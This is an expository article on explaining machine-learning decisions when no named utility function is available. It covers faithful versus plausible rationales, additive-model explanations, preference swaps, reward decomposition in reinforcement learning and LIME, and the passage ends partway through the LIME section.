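# Explaining the decisions of machine-learning models that expose no utility function

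## Rationales, utility functions and models that have none

A rationale is a statement of the reasons for one of a model's decisions, written for a person such as an applicant whom a bank has refused a loan, a doctor reading a computer's diagnosis, or an engineer looking for a fault. Research on producing such statements from machine-learning models is called explainability or interpretability. Producing them is difficult largely because few models compute a decision from parts that mean anything to the person asking.

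Two systems each choose between flat A, which is cheap and small, and flat B, which is expensive and roomy. The first rates each flat from 0 to 1 on price and on space, multiplies the price rating by 0.6 and the space rating by 0.4, and adds the results. Flat A, with ratings of 0.9 and 0.4, scores 0.70. Flat B, with 0.5 and 0.9, scores 0.66. The arithmetic shows that A won because its weighted lead of 0.24 on price exceeded its deficit of 0.20 on space. The second system is a neural network that learned from the past choices of thousands of tenants. It takes in the two listings and returns "flat A", but this output doesn't show whether the network responded to price, the postcode or which flat came first in the list.

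The weighted score is an example of a utility function, which gives each option a number, with higher numbers for the options the system prefers. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard conditions for such a function to exist. Preferences must be complete, meaning that for any two options the chooser prefers one or is indifferent, and transitive, meaning that a chooser who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. There is then a function $U$ with $U(x) > U(y)$ exactly when the chooser prefers x to y. The preferences fix only the order of the numbers. Squaring both scores in the example gives 0.49 and 0.44 and the same choice, so the size of a gap means little without further assumptions. The first system was easy to explain mostly because the parts that add up to its score had names. Explaining a choice by such parts is called utility decomposition.

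For the tenant, the network is a black-box model, meaning that people can observe or query it but the explanation doesn't use its internal workings. Even an engineer who has every weight of the network treats it as a black box if the explanation relies only on inputs and outputs. A method that needs only these is model-agnostic and works on any type of model. Applied to the flats, it might swap the order of the listings, raise the rent of flat A by fifty euros, or blank out the postcode, and record each time whether the answer changes.

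### Faithful and plausible

A rationale is faithful to the extent that it reflects what drove the model's decision. It is plausible to the extent that it convinces a person, whether or not it is faithful. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017) makes much the same distinction between descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, and persuasive ones, which match it less closely to suit the reader.

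In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that it is dangerous to confuse an explanation's plausibility with its faithfulness. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast of reoffending next to an explanation of it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on reasoning that the model never used. An unfaithful explanation can still help its readers. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would do better at their task with this system because the better-looking explanations accompany the correct answers, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model relied on.

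*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) supports this with experiments on models in a setting with a planted shortcut, a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but fails later. Training methods that made explanations more plausible improved their faithfulness less consistently, and one method made models more robust to the shortcut while the measured faithfulness of their explanations fell. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes both plausibility and faithfulness from whether an explanation helps people reach their goal. Sun calls this third quality "utility", a term unrelated to utility functions.

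Faithfulness has legal weight for some decisions. A lender in the United States that turns down an applicant must state the "principal reasons", and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, read both the regulation and the purpose of the underlying laws as requiring those reasons to reflect the real basis of the decision. They also show that researchers have turned "accurately reflects the model's behavior" into several different measurements, two of which can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. It seems safest to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend this, because an explanation simplifies the model and so will differ from it on some inputs.

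### Three things called a rationale

The literature uses the word "rationale" for at least three things, and they promise quite different amounts.

In work on text, a rationale is often a selection of words from the input. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) required the selection to be short and to give nearly the same prediction as the full text. They trained two networks together, one to pick words and one to predict from those words alone. For a beer review with five stars for appearance, the selection should be the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The training data had no labels showing which words to pick. Of the words the networks picked for appearance, 96% were in sentences that human annotators had marked as about appearance, compared with 81% for a method based on attention weights (the weights a network places on parts of its input).

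That 96% measures agreement with people. Researchers use overlap with human highlights to measure plausibility, according to *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021). The claim to faithfulness is based on the design, in which the predicting network sees only the selected words. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, found a flaw in this argument. The selecting network could make the decision itself and encode it in its selection, for instance by picking words near the start of the text for one class and near the end for another. To see whether the selections carried such information, they trained a separate classifier on only the positions of the selected words. On film reviews, where guessing gives 50%, it reached 69% for the design of Lei and colleagues. They acknowledge that the test doesn't prove the predicting network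 used the positions, but nothing in the design prevents it.

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) describes another failure using an invented review, whose writer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short. The selecting network might decide on the basis of "Iran" but pass on the word "disappointed", which looks like a good reason for the decision but wasn't the actual one. The paper concludes that selected words shouldn't count as an explanation by default, and raises the question of what has become interpretable if the selecting network is itself opaque.

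A rationale can also be an explanation that sounds like one a person would give. Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) use the word this way in *Automated Rationale Generation* to describe a game-playing program's explanations of its moves. They say these explanations need not reveal how the program decided.

In the ordinary sense, a rationale is a statement of why the model gave a particular output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) use the word this way in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, where they write of giving users "a rationale for why a prediction was made". Their example is a book recommendation that cites the reader's interest in Russian literature. If the recommendation was actually based on what other customers bought that week, the rationale is wrong even if it sounds sensible.

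From here on, "rationale" has this ordinary sense, and the other two senses are judged by it. Selected words or a human-sounding account count as a rationale only if there is evidence that they report what drove the output. Jacovi and Goldberg would replace the word with "highlights", because "rationale" suggests that a model has human-like intentions. Their objection is fair, and the word is not meant to imply such intentions here.

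### Why most models have no usable utility function

Most machine-learning models do not rank options for the person who wants an explanation. A classifier estimates the probability that an input belongs to a class. A reinforcement-learning policy maps the state of an environment to an action. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word), and it generates its answer to "flat A or flat B?" the same way it generates any other text.

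Each of these models was trained to improve some number, but that number is usually not a utility function, because it scores something other than the options being chosen between. Lei and colleagues trained their networks to reduce a loss that adds the squared error of the predicted ratings to penalties for selecting many words and for selecting scattered ones. This loss compares one setting of the networks with another. It doesn't help anyone choose between beers, since a beer correctly rated at one star and a beer correctly rated at five both have an error of zero. A reward model comes closer to a utility function because it scores a language model's answers in imitation of human judgments, but Mazeika and colleagues warn against equating it with the values of the language model it helped to train.

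However, the formal definition is easy to satisfy. If a program always recommends the flat with the higher predicted probability of acceptance, that probability is a utility function for its recommendations, but it doesn't explain them. The practical question is how much of a utility function an explainer can access, and there are roughly four cases.

Some models have no utility function. A classifier that labels a scan "tumour" does not rank options for its user to choose from. A model's preferences may also be circular. If it prefers flat A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of numbers to the flats can reproduce its choices. Mazeika and colleagues looked for such cycles in the choices that 23 language models made among 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. Cycles were much rarer in larger models, and made up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest.

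A utility function can be hidden, appearing only as a pattern in choices. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven language models in four domains, and on average these utilities predicted 94% of the choices held back from the fitting. They then gave the same models writing and translation tasks, with a promise that a winning entry would bring about some outcome. Judges compared the work a model did for an outcome it had ranked high with the work it did for one it had ranked low, without knowing which was which. They preferred the work for the high-ranked outcome 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. Work done under a plain instruction to try hard won 77% of such comparisons. So the fitted utilities describe how these models choose between outcomes, but it would be a mistake to cite them to explain how well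 a model wrote an essay.

Other systems expose a single score without named parts. *Explaining and Refining Decision-Theoretic Choices* (Klein, 1987) gives an early example from IBM, a program called JESQ that managed the disk space where print jobs wait. Its programmers had assigned each action a low, medium or high priority after weighing the operator's convenience, the cost of materials, the annoyance to users and other factors. Because each priority combined all these factors into one symbol, JESQ could at best have explained its choice between two actions by displaying their priorities. Modern reinforcement learning has the same problem with its Q-values, which are estimates of the future reward that follows an action. *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) offers "the action had the highest Q value given this state" as one possible explanation of a move, which is true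 but of little use to anyone outside the field.

An explainer can read the reasons off the function only when it has a full decomposition, like the weighted score for the flats. The type of model doesn't determine which case applies. The neural network for flats exposes no utility when it returns only "flat A", but if its makers also release the probability behind each answer, users have a bare score.

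### From decision analysis to black boxes

In the 1980s, researchers working on explaining a computer's choices generally had access to the utility function. Their problem was that doctors and machine operators didn't want to read mathematics. Klein proposed a program to justify choices made by a weighted sum, and expected the hard part to be pruning and arranging the reasons, since the model already contained more than enough to display. A year later, Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan (1988), in *A Methodology for Generating Computer-based Explanations of Decision-theoretic Advice*, described a program for physicians that compares the branches of a decision tree. It looks for differences in structure, or in the values of matching variables, that explain why one branch has a higher expected utility (the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). It then writes the justification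 in English, without formulas, probabilities or utilities. A survey by Horvitz, Breese and Henrion, *Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence*, treated explanation as one of the tasks decision theory could be used for, and Klein and Shortliffe (1995) continued this work in *A framework for explaining decision-theoretic advice*.

Neural networks expose no utility function of the kind these programs explained. In 1996 Craven and Shavlik extracted decision trees from trained networks, and in 2010 Štrumbelj and Kononenko used game theory to explain individual classifications. Ribeiro and colleagues argued in 2016 for keeping the explanation separate from the model, so that developers can use whatever model is most accurate, replace it without retraining the people who read the explanations, and compare two models in the same terms. They added that explanations can be tailored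 to the reader, citing one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently analysed 29,050. They conceded that a black box may be unacceptable where exact explanations are needed for legal or ethical reasons. That limitation remains, because a model-agnostic explanation is an inference about the model, whereas the reasons could be read directly from Klein's weighted sum.

The explainer first looks for a utility function whose parts have names, and uses it if there is one. Otherwise, the method depends on what the model outputs and what the person needs to know. The explainer can divide a prediction among its inputs, give a rule or the smallest change that would have altered the outcome, reconstruct a utility function from past choices, or, with a language model, use its stated reasons. The explainer writes the explanation only after gathering this evidence, because fluent wording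 makes an explanation more plausible whether or not the evidence supports it. The last step is to check that the finished wording claims no more than the evidence supports.

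## First step: look for a utility function and explain by its parts

Many systems contain a usable utility function that nobody has labelled as one. A credit scorecard awards points for each fact about an applicant and compares the total with a cut-off. Other additive models use a separate curve to convert each input into a number, then add the numbers. A route planner multiplies travel time, fuel and tolls by weights and returns the route with the lowest sum, so the sum is a utility function with its sign reversed. Some game-playing agents keep a separate estimate for each kind of reward and add the estimates before choosing a move. The documentation may call these numbers points, costs or values. An explainer can find them by locating the code that compares options and tracing back what went into the comparison.

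Klein's definition of an explicit model of choice is a useful guide to what to look for. An explicit model ranks things that correspond to things in the domain (such as therapies or dishes on a menu), represents the factors behind the choice, and combines them according to some theory of choice. Other models of choice are implicit, and Klein's examples include a fixed order of program statements, where only the programmer knows the reasons for the order, and most evaluation functions in the game-playing programs of the 1980s, whose reasons were hidden in the code.

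The parts also need names the reader understands. The last layer of a typical neural-network classifier computes a weighted sum, so it is additive in its inputs, but those inputs are often hundreds of learned features that nobody has named. A list of their exact contributions would not help an applicant.

### Do the parts add up?

Suppose the explainer has found a score $f$ and can query it. Take two of its inputs, let each switch between a low setting (0) and a high setting (1), and hold everything else fixed. If the score is additive in these inputs, then

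$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 0.$$

This holds because an additive score has the form $f(a,b) = c + g(a) + h(b)$. Raising $b$ from 0 to 1 adds $h(1) - h(0)$, whatever the value of $a$, so $f(1,1) - f(1,0)$ equals $f(0,1) - f(0,0)$ and their difference is zero. Any nonzero difference is interaction, the part of the output that depends on the inputs jointly.

The answer can depend on the scale. A logistic scorecard adds up points and converts the total into a probability with an S-shaped curve. The total is in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that something happens to the probability that it doesn't. Say the log-odds of repaying a loan are −3, plus 2 for a steady job and plus 1 for owning a home.

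| | Neither | Job only | Home only | Both | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −3 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.047 | 0.269 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.159 |

Log-odds and probabilities rank the scorecard's applicants in the same order, so both are utility functions, but only the log-odds decompose into a fixed contribution from each feature. Owning a home always adds 1 to the log-odds, whereas it raises the probability by 7 percentage points for an applicant without a steady job and by 23 points for one with a steady job. Few applicants think in log-odds. An explanation can still state that the job counted for twice as much as the home in the score, as long as it doesn't claim that the job added twice as many percentage points.

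Passing the test once is only weak evidence that the model is a sum. If the scorecard started at −2 and gave 2 points each for the job and the home, the four probabilities would be 0.119, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.881. Because these happen to be symmetric around 0.5, the test would return exactly zero on the probability scale too. The explainer should therefore repeat the test for other pairs and with the remaining inputs at other settings. For ten on-off inputs, a complete check covers 45 pairs at 256 settings each, or 11,520 tests. Anyone who has the formula can see whether it is a sum without running these tests.

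The explainer should also apply the test to the score before the cut-off, because the cut-off can change the result. If an applicant needs both the job and the home to clear the cut-off, the yes-or-no decision is 1 with both, 0 with either alone and 0 with neither. The test then gives 1 even though the score is a plain sum.

Some scores that are not sums of parts become sums after a change of scale. *Explaining Results of Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Erwig and Kumar, 2022) discusses a method that multiplies ratings, and notes that taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. No order-preserving change of scale helps when one feature reverses the effect of another. Suppose a balcony raises a flat's score on a quiet street and lowers it beside a motorway. Rescaling would preserve both the rise and the fall, but in an additive score the balcony would have the same effect on both streets.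 The explainer can instead treat balcony and street as one part ("outdoor space, given the street") or divide the interaction between them by a rule, as Shapley values do.

### The flats with three ratings

Let the system that rates flats now take location into account as well, with

$$U = 0.5 \times \text{price} + 0.3 \times \text{space} + 0.2 \times \text{location}.$$

Flat A has ratings of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9, and flat B has 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6. A high price rating means a low rent.

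| | Price | Space | Location | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A, weighted | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| Flat B, weighted | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| Difference | +0.15 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.09 |

The explanation should be based on the bottom row. Flat A gets 0.12 from space, so someone reading only the top row might list space among the reasons for choosing it, although space is the only respect in which it scores lower than flat B. The zero point of each rating is also arbitrary. If the system's makers had rated every flat 0.2 higher on space, flat A would get 0.18 from space and flat B 0.30, but the difference would still be −0.12.

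In *Designing and computing explanations for comparisons inferred from an additive value model*, Ouerdane holds that an additive model's recommendations need explaining like any others, although people sometimes regard them as self-evident once they have the numbers. Ouerdane (2026) gives part of the reason they need explaining in *Shedding Light on Explainability of Decisions Stemming from Additive Decision Models*. The model computes a total for each option and then compares the totals, whereas people tend to compare options directly, one criterion at a time.

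### Which reasons to give

With three criteria a rationale can mention every difference. With fifteen it can't, and the explainer needs a rule for leaving some out. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), define a minimal sufficient explanation for this purpose. Write $\Delta_c$ for the winning option's lead on criterion $c$, and let $d$ be the total size of its disadvantages:

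$$d = \sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0} |\Delta_c|.$$

The positive part of the explanation is the smallest set of advantages whose sum exceeds $d$. The explainer finds it by adding advantages, largest first, until the sum exceeds $d$. For the flats, $d$ is 0.12, so the price advantage of 0.15 is enough on its own. Location also favours flat A, but the choice would be the same without it. The explanation is therefore that flat A's lower price outweighs its smaller size.

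The second half of the definition gives the negative part, which shows why so many advantages were necessary. The negative part is the smallest set of disadvantages whose sum exceeds $v$, where $v$ is the sum of all the advantages in the explanation except the smallest. With price as the only advantage, $v$ is zero and space is enough. If flat B had a perfect rating for space, its total would rise to 0.67 and flat A's disadvantage on space would rise to 0.18, which is more than price alone can offset. The explanation would then need price and location, which sum to 0.21. The negative part would again be space, since 0.18 is more than the 0.15 from price alone.

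Erwig and Kumar apply much the same idea to cars. In their example, a BMW beats a Honda even though the Honda is cheaper and uses less fuel. The BMW's disadvantages total 0.04 and its lead on safety is 0.07, so safety alone is enough to explain the choice, and the explanation can leave out comfort.

Here, an explanation is sufficient if the advantages it lists outweigh the disadvantages the option actually has. Under a stricter definition, the option must still win even if everything the explanation leaves out had gone the other way. In one of Ouerdane's examples, an option has advantages worth 77, 52, 41 and 37, one disadvantage worth 128, and ties with its rival on two further criteria. The two largest advantages sum to 129, so they form a minimal sufficient explanation, but they are not enough under the stricter definition. One explanation that is enough adds the advantage of 41 and both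 ties. Its advantages sum to 170, which would beat the disadvantage even if the unmentioned 37 had counted against the option (165). Another lists all four advantages and only one of the ties, because their sum of 207 would still win if the other tied criterion, worth 59, had gone to the rival (187). Juozapaitis and colleagues defend the looser definition because the system's preference rests on the values it actually computed. That seems right for explaining a decision already made, but a reader who wants to know how safely it was made would learn more from the stricter definition.

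Sometimes the question is about a single option, such as "why did this flat score well?" To answer it, Klein and Shortliffe measured how compelling each objective is, and later work adapted their measure. The adapted measure is either how far the objective lifts the option above the worst possible case or how far it holds the option below the best one, whichever is larger. For flat A, the amounts are 0.40 for price, 0.18 for space and 0.18 for location. Location counts as a strength and space as a weakness, because a perfect rating for space would have added 0.18. A reason is worth mentioning if its amount stands out from the rest, as price does here. *An Empirical Study of the Influence of User Tailoring on Evaluative Argument* (Carenini and Moore, 2001) describes a program that uses an additive value function of the reader's own preferences to choose the content, order and wording of its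 arguments.

These rules all look reasonable, so choosing between them needs a justification. Labreuche (2011), in *A general framework for explaining the results of a multi-attribute preference model*, criticised earlier work for giving no formal justification of the arguments it selected. Labreuche's framework defines an ordering over the possible sets of arguments and selects one that no other set outranks. It also uses several kinds of reasoning, because clear and narrow wins need different explanations. If flat A were better in every respect, the rationale could simply be that. With margins like 0.21 against 0.18, leaving out any of the reasons would misrepresent how close the choice was.

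### Explaining by swaps

All of these explanations rely on weights, which are sometimes unknown. An advisory system may have only a few comparisons from its user, and many utility functions will fit them. *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (Belahcene, Labreuche and colleagues, 2015) deals with preferences that hold under every additive utility function consistent with those comparisons. Since there is no single set of weights to show, the paper explains such a preference as a chain of small steps called preference swaps. In each swap, an advantage on one attribute compensates for a disadvantage on another while everything else stays equal.

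Their example is a choice between two offices. The recommended office has a 45-minute commute, no gym, 450 square metres and a cost of €5,000. The alternative has a 15-minute commute, a gym, 180 square metres and a cost of €12,500. The explanation uses an imaginary third office with the alternative's commute and cost but the recommended office's size and lack of a gym. The user should prefer the recommended office to the imaginary one because the lower cost is worth the longer commute, and the imaginary one to the alternative because the extra space is worth more than the gym. By transitivity, the user should prefer the recommended office to the alternative. The explanation does not state any weights.

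For the flats, the intermediate step would be a flat with B's price and space and A's location, which scores 0.67. Flat A (0.70) beats this intermediate flat by trading space for price, and the intermediate flat beats flat B (0.61) on location alone.

Some preferences cannot be explained by a chain of two-attribute swaps. If the user's stated preferences refer to only two levels of each attribute, a chain exists exactly when each disadvantage can be paired with a different advantage that outweighs it. In the office data, a shorter commute, a gym and a larger size together outweigh a lower cost, but none of them reliably does so alone, so no chain can explain that preference. When a chain exists on two-level scales, it is short, with at most $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor + 2$ terms for $n$ attributes.

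With more levels, the chains can grow without limit, even for three attributes. Belahcene and colleagues prove this by constructing, for any whole number $p$, a set of stated preferences whose shortest explanation has length at least $2p$. The chain runs between the points $(0,0,0)$ and $(2p,-p,-p)$. It trades one unit of the first attribute against one of the second, then one of the first against one of the third, and keeps alternating. The stated preferences support these small trades but no larger one that would replace several of them. Belahcene and colleagues acknowledge that the chain as a whole fails to convince anyone, even though each step may be trivial to check.

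A remedy for the missing chains is to allow steps that weigh one criterion against several. Ouerdane illustrates this with two candidates who have marks in seven subjects, using a model with known weights. The better candidate leads by 126 weighted points in biology, 40 in forensic pathology and 36 in genetics, and trails by 70 in chemistry, 60 in diagnosis and 54 in epidemiology. One-for-one swaps fail because only the lead in biology is larger than any of the deficits. But biology outweighs diagnosis and epidemiology together (126 against 114), and forensic pathology and genetics together outweigh chemistry (76 against 70). These two comparisons cover each disadvantage exactly once and make up the whole explanation.

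Matching single advantages to single disadvantages is easy, but larger groups make the search harder. Deciding whether a suitable grouping exists is then NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Ouerdane solves this harder version with integer programming. When the groups could set one criterion against any number on the other side, explanations existed for more than 90% of the comparisons in synthetic data and more than 99% of those from a logistic regression that scores breast-tissue samples for tumours, where the sums are on the log-odds scale. The rest had none, which fits the observation in *Step-wise Explanations for the Additive Model* that keeping every step simple leaves some comparisons without an explanation. Even when an explanation exists, the shortest can be hard to find. *Comparing Options with Argument Schemes Powered by Cancellation* (2019) proves this for explanations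 that cancel the values two statements share, although checking whether a preference follows takes only polynomial time.

*Questionable Stepwise Explanations for a Robust Additive Preference Model* (2024) allows steps that hold under at least one utility function consistent with the user's comparisons, instead of requiring them to hold under all of them. For example, an explanation of a hotel recommendation might include the step that the user "might prefer" being close to the city over having breakfast. This lets the system explain more recommendations when it has little information about the user. Such a step works better as a question to the user than as a reason, because the user may well disagree with it.

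### Planners that weigh several costs

A planner chooses a whole course of action, so its alternatives are other plans, and a user can rarely list them. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, generate the alternatives automatically. Their robot crosses a building and tries to keep down its travel time, its expected collisions and its intrusion into private areas. The cost of action $a$ in state $s$ is

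$$C(s,a) = \sum_i k_i\, QA_i(s,a),$$

where $QA_i$ is the amount of concern $i$ and $k_i$ its weight. For each concern, the program solves the planning problem again while demanding an improvement on that concern. If it finds such a plan, it fills in a template with what the robot would gain, what it would lose, and the verdict that the gain "is not worth" the loss. If no plan does better on some concern, the explanation reports that the chosen plan is already the best possible on it.

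Users can also learn something about the weights from an explanation of this kind. In one of their examples, the robot rejects a route that is 5 minutes shorter because it has 0.4 more expected collisions. If the routes are equally intrusive, the robot must be treating a collision as worse than 12.5 minutes of delay, and a user can decide whether that is reasonable without seeing any $k_i$.

Sukkerd and colleagues tested the explanations on 106 crowdworkers. They excluded 7 whose answers showed they had misunderstood the task, which left 49 in a control group and 50 who received explanations. Each participant got a made-up set of priorities in dollars, such as $1 for every second of travel, and judged in three scenarios whether the robot's plan was the best available under those priorities. Half of the scenarios used plans that were best for the participant's priorities, and the other half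 used plans computed from different priorities. Both groups saw the plan on a map with its estimated time, collisions and intrusiveness. The explanation group also saw one to three alternatives with the trade-offs stated.

The odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times higher with explanations (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12), and confidence rose by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4. The effect looks less dramatic in terms of probability. The fitted coefficients imply that a typical participant's chance of a correct answer rose from about 68% to 89% when the robot shared the participant's priorities, and from about 44% to 75% when it didn't. The second comparison matters more in practice, since without explanations people failed more than half the time to notice that the robot was pursuing the wrong priorities. Some of the benefit probably came from seeing another plan with its figures, which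 participants could evaluate for themselves. The study didn't separate this from the effect of the wording.

### Agents that learn a value for each reward

A reinforcement-learning agent is harder to decompose because its Q-value for an action is a single learned number. When a racing agent swerves, that number doesn't show whether the agent was heading for the goal or avoiding an obstacle. But the reward used to train the agent is often a sum of named terms. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention the system OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2. Its reward combined more than ten quantities, including kills, deaths and net worth.

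Reward decomposition keeps these terms apart during training. The agent receives a reward $R_c$ for each type $c$ and learns a component Q-value $Q_c(s,a)$, the future reward of type $c$ that it can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. The components add up to the ordinary value, $Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$. To explain why the agent preferred $a_1$ to $a_2$, the explainer subtracts one set of components from the other:

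$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2).$$

Juozapaitis and colleagues call this a reward difference explanation and draw it as a bar chart. It has the same form as the bottom row of the flats table, with reward types in place of price and space, and a minimal sufficient explanation shortens it in the same way.

The difficulty is learning the right components. Van Seijen and colleagues had already trained agents with separate components in 2017, in a design called the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), but their aim was faster learning. After each step to a new state $s'$, HRA moves every component towards

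$$r_c + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_c(s',a').$$

The maximum is a separate one for each component. HRA therefore trains the estimate for gold as if the agent would pursue only gold from then on, and the estimate for treasure as if it would pursue only treasure. One agent can't do both, so the sum generally overestimates what it will get. Decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ) first finds the action that is best overall,

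$$a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a'),$$

and then moves every component towards $r_c + \gamma Q_c(s',a^+)$. All the components now describe the same future behaviour. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that they converge to the correct values for the optimal policy, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The proof covers agents that store their values in a table. For neural networks the evidence is experimental.

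Part of that evidence comes from Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold bars and treasure, where the researchers could compute the true components and compare them with the learned ones. The network version of drQ had almost no error by the end. HRA's error stayed large, and in the cell directly below the treasure its agent kept moving right, into the wall, until the episode ended. The components explain this behavior. Moving up collects the treasure, worth 15, and ends the episode. Moving into the wall delays the treasure by one step, which lowers HRA's treasure estimate by only 0.15 at a discount factor of 0.99, and it preserves the gold estimate because the episode continues. As long as the gold estimate is above 0.15, moving into the wall has the higher total estimate, so the agent chooses it at every step.

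HRA's bars are faithful to how the agent chose, because it added up exactly those numbers, but they wrongly predict what it will collect. An explanation such as "it moved right because it expected gold and treasure" would be accurate about the cause of the move, but a reader who concluded that the agent would collect gold would be mistaken.

The same researchers used the bars to look for faults in Lunar Lander, a simulated rocket landing. Agents that landed well based their decisions almost entirely on shaping rewards, extra rewards that designers add to guide learning, for example for being close to the landing pad. The rewards for landing safely and not crashing hardly affected their decisions. The bars also showed large positive values for penalties, which can never be positive, and the researchers traced these to early optimiser errors that training then amplified. These are case studies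 by experts examining their own agents, so they show that decomposition can expose faults but not how often it will. The bars can show that an agent expects a larger loss from crashing after one action than after another, but they don't show what in the state made a crash seem likely, because the network that produced each component is still a black box.

### Whether people can read the bars

Septon, Huber and colleagues tested reward bars on people outside the field in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022). After screening, their two studies had 127 crowdworkers for a motorway-driving game and 159 for Pacman. In each game, they trained agents with different priorities. One driving agent, for example, received 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right-hand lane. For each pair of rewards,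 participants had to work out which one the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent.

The experiment independently varied whether participants saw reward bars and how the situations they saw were chosen. Some groups saw a sample of situations the agent commonly met, and others saw situations selected by HIGHLIGHTS, a method that picks moments when the choice of action matters most. Groups without bars watched short videos, while groups with bars saw still images.

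Reward bars improved the answers in both games. Among participants who saw common situations, the difference was significant for driving (p = 0.014) and stronger for Pacman (p < 0.001). HIGHLIGHTS alone helped only in Pacman, and adding it to the bars brought no significant overall gain. It may have helped when two of an agent's priorities were nearly equal. Participants correctly judged whether the agent described above put speed before lane changes 55% of the time with both aids, 44% with bars only, 26% with HIGHLIGHTS only and 18% with neither, though several of the confidence intervals overlap. Even in the best groups, only about three in ten participants noticed that one Pacman agent slightly preferred eating ghosts to eating ordinary pills.

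Two features of the design weaken the result somewhat. For Pacman, the researchers determined the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which the bars displayed, so the groups with bars had something close to the answer key. The agents also used HRA, whose components can misstate what an agent will go on to collect. Septon and colleagues describe the bars as reflecting the agent's true decision-making, which is true of how the agent compares actions but not of the forecast of what it will collect. A finding that seems more general is that participants with bars gave better answers than those with videos but did not rate their confidence or satisfaction correspondingly higher, so asking them whether the explanation helped would have missed most of the benefit.

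### When nobody kept the parts separate

All of these methods need named parts, which designers usually define before training. They choose a scorecard's criteria and a planner's costs, and drQ needs the separate rewards at every step of learning. Someone who receives a finished agent that has a single Q-value, or that only outputs actions, can no longer define the parts before training.

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) recovers the parts of the reward function after training, without retraining the agent. The system has a language model identify the components in the function's code and rewrite the function to return each one separately. It then runs the trained agent in a simulator and records how much of each component follows from an action, and when. In the test case, an agent controls two pumps to keep the water in two tanks at set levels. The reward is a penalty for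 the error in each tank plus a small penalty for abrupt changes in the pumps. The decomposed rewards showed that the agent first reduced the error in the second tank, then in both.

The values come from simulated behaviour rather than the agent's own estimates, so they avoid HRA's false forecasts if the simulator is accurate. But this was an easy case, because the reward was already a sum of three terms with obvious meanings. If a reward function multiplies speed by a safety factor, the two interact and can't be rewritten as a sum of separate terms on the original scale. Kim and colleagues report that their system, using the best model, matched 97.5% of test questions to the right explanation tool, but this figure doesn't measure how often the rewritten rewards were correct. An explainer can easily check part of that, because the new components must add up to the old reward at every step.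 A person has to check the names, because the components could add up correctly even if the one labelled "safety" had nothing to do with safety.

The approach requires both the reward code and a simulator, and a bank's customer or an outside auditor usually has neither. If they can query the model, they can divide its output among the inputs or fit a utility function to its choices, but with either method they are estimating the parts instead of reading them from the code.

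## Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Attribution methods such as LIME and Shapley values query a model many times with changed inputs and condense the results into one number for each input's contribution. If the model is a sum of parts, Shapley values recover the differences between options on each part without access to the formula. For other models, the output looks the same but supports fewer conclusions.

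### LIME

A model too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave simply around a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) built LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) on this idea in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME fits a surrogate model, a simple model that has to imitate the black box well only near the case in question.

Take a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The explainer starts by cutting a post into parts that a person can recognise, in this case words. (For an image, the parts are patches of similar pixels.) LIME then deletes a random number of randomly chosen words, queries the classifier on what remains, and repeats this, typically a few thousand times. Each shortened post $z$ gets a weight that falls with its distance $D$ from the original post $x$:

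$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The width $\sigma$ determines how quickly the weight falls. Let $z'$ be the list of ones and zeros that records which words survived, and $f(z)$ the classifier's output. LIME looks for the linear model $g(z') = w \cdot z'$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

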